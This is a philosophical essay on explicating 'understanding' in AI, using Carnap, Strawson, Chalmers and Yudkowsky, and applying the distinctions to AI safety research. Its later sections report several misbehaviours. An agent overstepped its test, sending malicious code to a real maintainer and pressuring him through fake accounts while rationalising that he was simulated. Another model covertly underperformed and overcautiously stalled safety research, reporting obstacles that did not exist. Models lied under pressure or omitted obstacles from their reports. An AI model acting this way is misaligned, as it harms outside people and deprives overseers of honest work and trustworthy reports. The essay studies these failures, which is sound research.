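The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing vague concepts with more exact ones, which he called explication. Pinder lists Carnap's four requirements for the new concept. It should be similar enough to the old one to do its job in most cases. It should also be precise, simple and fruitful, meaning that it helps us state general laws. Carnap's example was replacing "warmer", which describes how things feel, with "temperature". Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, thermometers give the word an exact use, and temperature appears in laws about gases. Astronomers did something similar after they discovered Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, when they redefined "planet" in a way that excluded both.

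A profile of test scores and internal measurements would be an explication of "understands". In 1963 P. F. Strawson objected that giving scientific definitions of everyday concepts is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder reconstructs the objection using a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. The plate can't be both, and there seems to be no reason to say that only one of them is wrong, so we seem forced to conclude that it is neither. If we talk only about temperature, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer reading doesn't have to match anyone's sensations. But we still don't know what was wrong with the argument about warmth or why it seemed convincing, and Strawson thought a solution had to explain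 both.

The Chinese room produces a similar puzzle. It seems obvious that the man inside doesn't understand Chinese, but it also seems odd to deny that something that answers so well understands it. A list of what the room can do won't help anyone who is drawn to both conclusions. They need an account of how we ordinarily use "understand" and why that use leads to both conclusions here.

Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, a precision cutting instrument, and nobody accuses her of avoiding the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Patrick Maher answered that this is because her problem was never about the pocketknife. Both points seem right. A hospital choosing a diagnostic model is like the bacteriologist and needs graded measurements, but someone puzzled by the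 Chinese room is asking about understanding in the everyday sense of the word.

Maher thinks explication can help that person too. If the exact concept has some property, and has matched the everyday concept well in other cases, that is a reason to think the everyday concept has the property as well. Pinder accepts this, but points out that the comparison works only if we keep using the old concept alongside the new one. So measurements may clarify the everyday concept of understanding, but not by replacing it. According to *The Old Problem Problem*, Strawson's objection has had no fully satisfactory answer in over sixty years. But the objection doesn't refute the third premise, because a puzzle about our concept isn't a further fact about the model.

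### Combining the scores

People who accept separate scores may still want to know which of two systems understands better. Suppose a tester gives two medical models scores from 0 to 1 on three criteria:

| | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases | Explaining answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| System B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If all three criteria count equally, B is ahead, with an average of 0.70 to A's 0.67. If familiar cases get a weight of 0.6 and the other two criteria get 0.2 each, A's total is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.76, and B's is 0.66. A's total minus B's is 0.3 times the first weight minus 0.4 times the second, so A leads whenever the first weight is more than a third larger than the second.

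More testing would make the scores more accurate, but it wouldn't determine how much weight each criterion should get, and neither does the everyday concept. A poll could show which criteria people consider most important, but it would only measure their opinions, and they would probably disagree. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they depend on how the tester happened to divide up the criteria. If she split unfamiliar cases into rare diseases and unusual patients, and counted all four criteria equally, unfamiliar cases would make up half the total instead of a third.

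A purpose gives a reason for choosing one set of weights over another. A clinic that treats common illnesses and sends everyone else to a specialist should give the most weight to familiar cases, while a centre for rare diseases should give the most to unfamiliar ones. A purpose can even rule out averaging. If the low score of 0.4 means that a model misses dangerous combinations of drugs, excellent explanations don't make up for it. Pinder reports that Jonah Schupbach similarly argues that our aims determine whether similarity or fruitfulness, two of Carnap's requirements, matters more.

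We rarely have to think about how to weight the criteria when we compare people, because their abilities tend to go together. A doctor who is better than a colleague with familiar cases is usually better with unfamiliar ones too, and then she ranks higher whatever the weights. The abilities of language models are less closely linked, so the choice of weights matters more. A believer in essences may object that a ranking that changes with our purposes can't be a ranking of real understanding. A defender of the replacement thesis can agree, and hold that there are facts about each score but no fact about which system understands better overall, unless one of them does at least as well as the other on every criterion.

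### Thresholds

For each kind of case, a hospital has to decide whether or not a doctor should check a model's diagnosis before anyone acts on it. Suppose a check costs £5 and always catches a mistake, and a missed mistake costs £500 on average. Skipping the check saves money only if the model is wrong less than 1% of the time (5 ÷ 500 = 0.01). For a minor task where a missed mistake costs £50, the limit is 10%. A model that is wrong 5% of the time on both tasks therefore needs checking on the first but not on the second, solely because a missed mistake costs more on the first.

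Needing a yes-or-no answer doesn't mean there is a yes-or-no fact to find. Many countries let people vote at 18, although maturity develops gradually. We often use "understands" to mark a threshold of this kind, as when a surgeon says that a trainee understands a procedure and lets her do it alone. Two hospitals with different thresholds can therefore give different answers about the same model without contradicting each other. But an answer can mislead people who don't know the threshold behind it. A hospital that reads "this model understands prescriptions" may need a stricter threshold than the hospital that wrote it, because it has much more to lose from a mistake.

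### Banning the disputed word

Some arguments about whether a model understands may be only about the word "understand". Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* illustrates the problem with a story from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. People arguing about whether the man goes round the squirrel have nothing left to dispute once they distinguish two meanings of "going round". He does go round it if the phrase means being north, then east, then south, then west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

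Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and see whether the two sides still disagree about something that was part of the original dispute. If they do, the dispute wasn't wholly verbal, and they can argue about that remaining disagreement instead. Otherwise, it was probably only verbal. When the two sides define the word differently, they can give each definition its own numbered word. For example, "freedom₁" might be the ability to do what one wants, and "freedom₂" the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. People who argue about free will can then check whether they disagree about which of these moral responsibility requires.

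We can try this on the two scientists who disagreed about the programs that predict how far an object falls. Without the word "understands", they agree that the table got the higher score and that the formula captures the law behind the measurements. They have nothing left to disagree about, unless it is which program to use. In the argument about Bender and Koller's octopus, a factual dispute remains even with the word banned. One side predicts that a learner trained only on text will fail to give useful advice about a bear, while the other says that it could succeed. Evidence from current models has largely settled this dispute.

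Chalmers thinks that, at this point, asking which of the numbered words is *really* understanding is only asking how people use a word, and that it would be "fetishistic" to care about the answer for its own sake. He makes an exception for when something depends on the word itself. For example, if a contract requires a system that "understands" spoken orders, a court may have to decide what counts as understanding.

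Chalmers gives a similar answer to philosophers who say they are investigating the thing and not the concept, such as Hilary Kornblith, who describes his theory as an account of knowledge itself. Chalmers suggests that they would do better to say what they want knowledge to explain, and then show that some state explains it. He recommends treating belief the same way, by asking which states can play which of belief's roles. Shevlin's profile of belief is close to this in spirit.

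*Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* objects that Chalmers has no theory of what makes two meanings belong to the same topic, and that he assumes we control what our words mean. Coliva has a related worry that if we split a concept into several exact ones, they may have no more in common than a bank that lends money and the bank of a river, unless something connects them. Stokhof asks who has the authority to redesign a concept and who will persuade everyone else to adopt the new version. If a company announced that its model "understands₁" medicine, most readers would soon forget the number, and Chalmers agrees that terms introduced by definition quickly drift from their definitions. These are good reasons to doubt that philosophers can reform the language, but they are weaker objections to using the ban as a test, because two people who want to know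 whether they really disagree can avoid a word for an hour without changing its meaning for anyone else.

### Consciousness and the limits of the ban

Chalmers thinks the test fails for a few very basic concepts. Suppose two people agree about everything that happens in a mouse's brain and everything the mouse does, but disagree about whether it is conscious. If we ban "conscious", they can say they disagree about whether the mouse has experiences, and if we ban that too, about whether there is something it is like to be a mouse. Eventually they run out of synonyms, but that doesn't show that their dispute was only verbal. Chalmers calls this a bedrock dispute. Dennett, by contrast, argued that once we know what a creature can tell apart, report and so on, no real question about its consciousness is left. Chalmers admits he has no foolproof way to decide which concepts are bedrock.

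If he is right about consciousness, and if understanding requires it, the replacement thesis fails. The second premise would be false because nobody has an agreed way to check whether a model is conscious. The third would be false too, because we could check everything else and still not know whether the model understands. A graded answer might not be possible either. Someone coming round from an anaesthetic may be only dimly aware of the room, but it is natural to think that dim awareness is still experience, and that there is nothing halfway between having some experience and having none.

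Sloman disagreed, since he regarded "consciousness" as another loose word for a cluster of abilities. When a foetus winces, some people see pain and others a mere reflex, and he argued that research can't settle which it is while they disagree about what would count as evidence. He recognised that a "residual seductive question" remains even after a complete comparison between a machine and a human being. You attend to your own pain and ask whether the machine has *this*. Sloman compared that to pointing at a spot in empty space and asking whether your finger will be in *this* place in five minutes. The question seemed to make sense before Einstein, but there is no such thing as the same place except in relation to other things. He concluded that the question about machines is ultimately an ethical one, which calls for a decision about how to treat them.

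This doesn't settle the question if there is a fact about what the machine feels. Deciding that lobsters feel nothing wouldn't make boiling them painless. If there is no such fact, we still need reasons for how we treat a machine, so we have to say which of its similarities to us matter morally. Sloman was right that people may have to decide how to treat machines before they agree about consciousness. But someone can accept graded answers about how well a model understands algebra and still think that whether it can suffer has a yes or no answer.

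### Disguised queries

Chalmers's ban can be used when people disagree or when someone has a thesis to state. A parable by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests what to do when there is only a question. In *Disguised Queries*, a new factory worker has to sort blue, egg-shaped objects called bleggs from red cubes called rubes. Bleggs are also furry, flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. When a purple egg arrives, a senior colleague says that it's obviously a blegg. The worker asks why the objects need to be sorted, and learns that bleggs contain the metal vanadium and rubes contain palladium.

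Vanadium now looks like the essence of a blegg. But only about 98% of ordinary bleggs contain it, compared with 95% of purple ones and 92% of hard ones. There are only two bins, so a worker who can judge only by appearance puts all of these in the blegg bin, even though some are more likely than others to contain vanadium.

Then a scanner finds palladium in an object that looks like an ordinary blegg. Someone collecting the metal should put it with the rubes. But nearly all bleggs glow faintly in the dark, including those that contain palladium, so someone predicting whether this one will glow should treat it as a blegg. We already know what it looks like, what it contains and how it will probably behave, so asking whether it is *really* a blegg adds nothing. According to the essay, the question stands in for different queries on different occasions, and we would have no reason to ask it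 without one of them.

"Does this model understand contract law?" can stand for several queries too. A lawyer may want to know whether the model can handle a clause nobody has used before, and a law professor whether it can explain a ruling to students. A grieving person who asks whether a chatbot understands may want to know whether it feels anything. We can find the query by asking what difference a yes would make to the person asking. A dictionary definition of "understand" won't help any of them. For example, it doesn't tell the lawyer what the model will do with the new clause.

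Someone who believes in essences will say that they want to know whether the model understands, and that this question doesn't stand in for any other. They might be right, but they should be able to say how a model that really understands would differ from one that only seems to. If the difference is consciousness, their question is a real one, though perhaps nobody can answer it yet. If they can't name any difference, it is hard to see what they want to know.

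### Whether the concept comes back under another name

When a doctor asks whether a model understands a disease, she usually wants to know whether to trust its diagnosis. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that she can't avoid the concept of understanding by asking only about trust, because she will end up bringing it back under another name.

Queloz and Beckmann imagine her trying to do without it. She could describe the model as a mathematical function that turns text into probabilities, but that is true whether the diagnosis is correct or absurd. If she calls the model a pattern-matcher, she has to distinguish patterns that reflect the causes of the disease from patterns in the wording of the notes. A score of 95% on a medical benchmark doesn't help enough, because a model can reach it partly through shortcuts that fail on an unusual case. She could look up how the model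 did on similar patients, but which patients are similar depends on what is causing the illness, and she was using the model to find that out.

So she has to ask how the model arrives at its answers. Is it sensitive to the things that would make a difference to the disease? Would its diagnosis stay the same if the wording changed in a way that doesn't matter? Does the diagnosis fit with its answers about complications and treatment? Has it learned a rule that covers many cases? Philosophers have proposed each of these features as the mark of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that any vocabulary good enough for the doctor's purpose will bring back the concept of understanding, or at least a recognisable descendant of it.

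This is a strong argument against describing language models only in statistical terms, and against the view that how a model works doesn't matter if the results are good, but it does little to weaken the replacement thesis. The doctor example brings back a set of questions about the model, most of which have graded answers and none of which requires a single defining feature. Queloz and Beckmann's own definition of understanding comes in degrees and applies only to a stated task and range of cases.

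She probably doesn't have to bring back the concept of *understanding* either. Weather forecasters ask much the same questions about their computer simulations, such as whether a simulation responds correctly to a warmer sea, whether a trivial change in the data would alter the forecast, and whether the predicted winds fit the predicted pressures. They use the answers to decide how far to trust the simulation, and few of them would say that it understands the weather. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that it does, to some degree, in their sense of the word. But if someone agreed with them about everything the simulation represents and predicts, and objected only to the word "understands", the disagreement would not count as real by Chalmers's test. The argument shows that doctors need these distinctions, but not that they have to describe them in terms of understanding.

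The choice of word can still matter because, as Chalmers points out, a word's accepted meaning affects which questions people raise and which inferences they naturally draw. "Understands" is short, and doctors already use it to separate students who have grasped a subject from those who have memorised it. But it also encourages them to assume that a language model that can explain preeclampsia will recognise it in a patient, which isn't a safe assumption. Queloz and Beckmann's definition makes this clear, but doctors who have only seen "understands preeclampsia" in a sales brochure probably won't know it.

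## What the distinctions change in AI safety

A doctor choosing a diagnostic model worries mainly that it will make mistakes. AI safety researchers also worry that a model will know the right answer but give a different one, or that it will hide its ability to do a task by not doing it. Asking whether the model understands won't separate these problems, but more specific comparisons can, such as between what it knows and what it says.

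| Safety question | What to find out | A comparison that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model lie or make a mistake? | What it holds true | Its answers with and without pressure to say something false |
| Will it act on what it knows? | Whether its judgements control its actions | What it says about an action and what it does |
| Could it have done better? | Its ability, apart from its effort | The same task under two descriptions |
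| Has it learned a rule? | How it handles unfamiliar cases | Tests that resemble its training and tests that don't |

### Lying and being wrong

Suppose a model tells a nurse that a drug is safe in pregnancy when it isn't. If the model believed the drug was safe, it made a mistake, and better medical training might prevent the next one. If it believed the drug was dangerous but had instructions to promote it, it lied, and more medical knowledge won't help. On a common definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false, so a lie can turn out to be true. Suppose a model wrongly believes a drug is dangerous but tells the nurse it is safe in order to please the manufacturer. The nurse gets correct information from a dishonest answer, and a test that only compares answers with the facts would miss the dishonesty.

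An honesty test therefore has to establish what a model believes before it can count a statement as a lie. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues ask a model about a fact in more than one neutral way and credit it with a belief only if its answers agree. They also put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false, such as defending a company's reputation. They count its statement there as a lie if it contradicts the belief, but they don't count evasion as lying. They score accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the facts. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and many leading models of the time lied readily under pressure.

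This method treats the answer a model gives without pressure as its belief. That is reasonable for most facts, but a model with a lasting reason to mislead people about something would give the same false answer with and without pressure, and the test would record the answer as an honest mistake. Comparing statements with beliefs can also miss omissions, because a report can mislead its reader without containing a false sentence. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

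### What feedback on answers can't guarantee

It is harder to train a model to be honest about things its developers can't check. Christiano and colleagues call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. A fact is latent for someone who can't observe it directly. Neptune's position was latent for the astronomers who inferred it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. An AI system may have better instruments than its developers, or it may infer more from the same data. For example, a drone and its operator may both receive the drone's laser measurements, but only the drone can work out from them what lies ahead.

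*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a limit on what training can achieve here. In its main example, a model receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. The developers have the same measurements, so they can check its answers about temperature. But they have no measurement of sunshine, so their feedback on answers about sunshine can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

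Suppose the developers assume that the sun shines on every warm, dry day, and that this happens to be right throughout training. One model reports its own best estimate of whether the sun is shining. Another predicts which answer the developers will accept. If both are accurate, they give the same answers in training and earn the same rewards. Later, on a warm, dry day, the wind points to thick cloud. The developers mark the honest model wrong for saying that the sun isn't shining and mark the other model right for saying that it is.

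The theorem is that feedback-based training cannot guarantee an honest agent if it depends only on the agent's behaviour, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training gives developers no way to favour an honest agent over one that simulates their evaluation.

The proof idealises both agents and beliefs. It deals with "robustly capable" agents, which choose the best possible policy however their environment changes, and no real model does that. It represents an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its environment, so someone who denies that AI systems have beliefs can read the theorem as a claim about internal models. "Certain" is also a demanding standard, and the theorem doesn't establish how often training will go wrong. The same paper shows that, in some circumstances, correct feedback can give an agent an incentive to answer honestly.

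Even so, the result means that a perfect record on questions the developers can check doesn't guarantee honesty on questions they can't. It doesn't cover methods that examine the model's internal activity, which gives model-based accounts a practical use here, although current tools for reading that activity aren't reliable enough to establish whether the model is honest on those questions.

### Knowing that an action is harmful

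In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. The attack caused no real-world harm.

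Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. In its first statement, quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, AISI said it was uncertain when the agent "understood" that its actions were real and how far it "believed" it was in a fictional scenario. By October, when AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), its researchers had broken this uncertainty into questions that experiments could answer.

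On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue, with simulated responses in place of the internet, or asked it about the maintainer. Once they had added about four pieces, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

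The model's answers about harm were almost useless for predicting what it would do. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

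This may be partly because the question draws attention to something the model wasn't considering. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Similarly, a driver in a hurry may not notice she has blocked someone's garage, though she would admit it at once if asked.

But inattention doesn't explain how Mythos 5 handled the evidence it did consider. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. Mythos 5's most common one was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes cited the year, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although it had come into use that June. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In the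 runs with all 16 additions, the researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, and the further it got into the task, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they lacked the information about training to test this. Anthropic found similar "biased reasoning" in an incident of its own and looked for the cause in its training, but couldn't identify a single cause. The situation alone wasn't responsible, because models responded to it very differently. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed AISI's incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs and three other models in 0–13%.

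The main theories of belief may disagree about whether Mythos 5 believed that the maintainer was real, but a developer can act on the result without choosing between them. Whatever led the model to call the attack harmful when questioned didn't control what it did. The false justifications are also a problem for anyone who relies on a model's written reasoning to detect misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

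The researchers then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Anthropic models may be better behaved, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested on whether they would act as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models' low rates are good evidence of how they behave when they suspect such a test, but weaker evidence of how they behave otherwise. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have acted differently if it had taken them to be real. AISI's researchers recommend taking such behaviour seriously anyway, because Mythos 5 had attacked a real person while stating that the person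 was simulated.

### Ability and effort

A low score may mean that a model can't do a task or that it didn't try. This is the distinction between competence and performance again, but here the model's own tendency to hold back causes the gap. If a laboratory tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a model that holds back will seem safer than it is.

OpenAI's researchers had a related problem when they used GPT-6 Astra for safety research. The model added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. One project was stuck for days until the researchers switched to another model.

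For its report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content, according to IT之家's Chinese news article *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like research on improving AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

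The technical content was the same in both versions, so a lack of programming skill can't explain the difference. Astra may have held back on both, so the higher figure doesn't show the limit of its ability.

OpenAI then recalculated the gap of 6 percentage points after removing different groups of runs. Without the runs in which Astra openly refused, the gap was still 5 points. It was 4.7 points when OpenAI also removed the runs in which Astra's reasoning stated a decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run whose reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. This links the poor work to ethical doubt but doesn't prove that doubt caused it, because the runs that prompted doubt may have differed in other ways.

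thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes two further findings. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits the idea that it was being overcautious. In employees' everyday use, its reasoning showed an explicit decision to withhold help without telling them in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These rates are small, but OpenAI thinks they may understate the problem, since in the experiment most of the gap came without any such statement.

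During reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points. According to IT之家, one automatic grader scored secretly giving less help more favourably than openly refusing or doing the whole job, but OpenAI couldn't establish that this caused the increase.

An open refusal would have done less damage. A researcher whose model refuses can use a different one, but if the model pretends to try, she may conclude that her idea doesn't work. In April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by the four models it tested, although some of them often refused to take part.

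### Learning a rule or learning the cases

Developers want a model to behave well even in situations they didn't think of. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of training older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. It also helped to train models on stories in which AI systems behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

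The audits could expose a model that had learned only to match familiar cases, as could the times missing from the table of falling distances. So there is good evidence that, for these models, some kinds of training produce more general good behaviour than practice on the test does.

It is less clear that the models grasped the reasons. Stories also helped, and they might work by giving a model a character to imitate. One could test this with cases where the usual reason for a rule doesn't apply. Suppose a model has learned not to search through people's private messages, and a user asks it to find an address in her own messages. A model that grasps the point of the rule will help her, while one that reacts to the words "private messages" may refuse.

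GPT-6 Astra's trouble with safety research may be a failure of this kind. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, suggested in a comment quoted by thezvi that safety research resembles the tasks that models think they should refuse, but not closely enough for them to refuse openly. Studying how a model might evade a monitor looks a lot like helping it do so, though the purpose is the opposite. Mythos 5 failed differently. It could often say that the attack was out of scope and harmful, so it had some grasp of the rule, but it didn't apply the rule while working on the task.

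### The dispute over "scheming"

Safety researchers say a model is scheming if it secretly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. Summerfield and colleagues, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), argue that research on scheming repeats the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach sign language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and some people concluded that she had invented a name for it, but she might have signed for the water and then for the bird. Recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, later suggested that many of his signs had followed prompts from his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues say that AI research likewise gives too much weight to striking anecdotes, uses too few control conditions, lacks a clear theory of what scheming is, and uses mental language that goes beyond the evidence. They don't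 deny that AI systems might scheme, and they think the possibility deserves better research.

One reply is that danger depends on what a system does, whatever we call it. A maintainer who receives malicious code has the same problem whether the agent schemed, misunderstood its task or has no mind. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to make this idea measurable by counting "covert actions", defined as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". Covert actions are much easier to test for than a hidden plan, although showing that one was deliberate still requires some evidence of what the model knew.

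The reply answers the complaint about words but not the one about evidence. Researchers also have to predict what a model will do in situations they haven't tested, which requires knowing why it acted as it did. If GPT-6 Astra were trying to obstruct safety research, researchers might expect its worst work on the most important projects. If it is overcautious, they would expect poor work on anything that looks dangerous, and worse work after a reminder to be careful. OpenAI observed that such reminders made the work worse. It also found no sign of a strategy in a large sample of the model's reasoning, though it couldn't rule out motives that the model never wrote down. Calling the behaviour "sabotage" from the start would have favoured the less likely explanation.

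The more innocent explanation uses mental words too. Marcus Williams, also quoted by thezvi, suggested that the model "thinks these tasks are sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse explicitly. Both hypotheses are hard to state briefly without saying what the model thinks or wants. Control conditions therefore matter more than vocabulary, because they can show which description better predicts the model's behaviour.

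In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) gives a reason to keep some language of this kind. Knowing which concepts are active inside a model isn't enough for safety. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. It also matters whether a model that represents a war is predicting one or aiming at one. Chalmers suggests speaking of models, goals and probabilities, which people don't usually take to require a mind, since even a thermostat can have a goal in this sense.

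This avoids much of the over-ascription that worries Summerfield and colleagues, while keeping the difference between predicting a war and wanting one. But if a thermostat has goals, saying that an agent has one tells us little, so researchers also have to say how the agent pursues it. AISI's study of Mythos 5 comes close to this standard. The researchers varied what the model knew, compared it with other models and explained why they judged each argument invalid. They use the psychological term "motivated reasoning" mainly to describe a pattern that others can check, which is that the model's errors all favoured carrying on with the attack. They admit that the motives themselves are difficult to analyse.

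### Where the essence question makes no difference

Searle could accept all these findings and still deny that any of the models understood anything. With a suitable rulebook and an internet connection, the man in his room could send the same malicious code without understanding it. Someone who agrees with Searle therefore has as much reason to restrict an agent's access as someone who thinks the agent understands. UK AISI similarly concludes from the incident that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Whether an agent should be able to delete files or spend money, and when a person must approve its actions, also depends on what it might do and how much damage that could cause.

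People cause harm when they treat an answer to the essence question as a prediction of what a system can or will do. Searle's argument allows a program to do anything a person can do, so it doesn't support the claim that a system can't break into a computer because it doesn't really understand computers. Given how Mythos 5 behaved, it is just as unsafe to assume that a system won't do something because it really understands that the act is wrong.

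Whether a model is conscious may matter a great deal to how we should treat it. If retraining caused a model to suffer, its developers would have a moral reason to look for another method. But they would still have to test whether any method had made the model safer.
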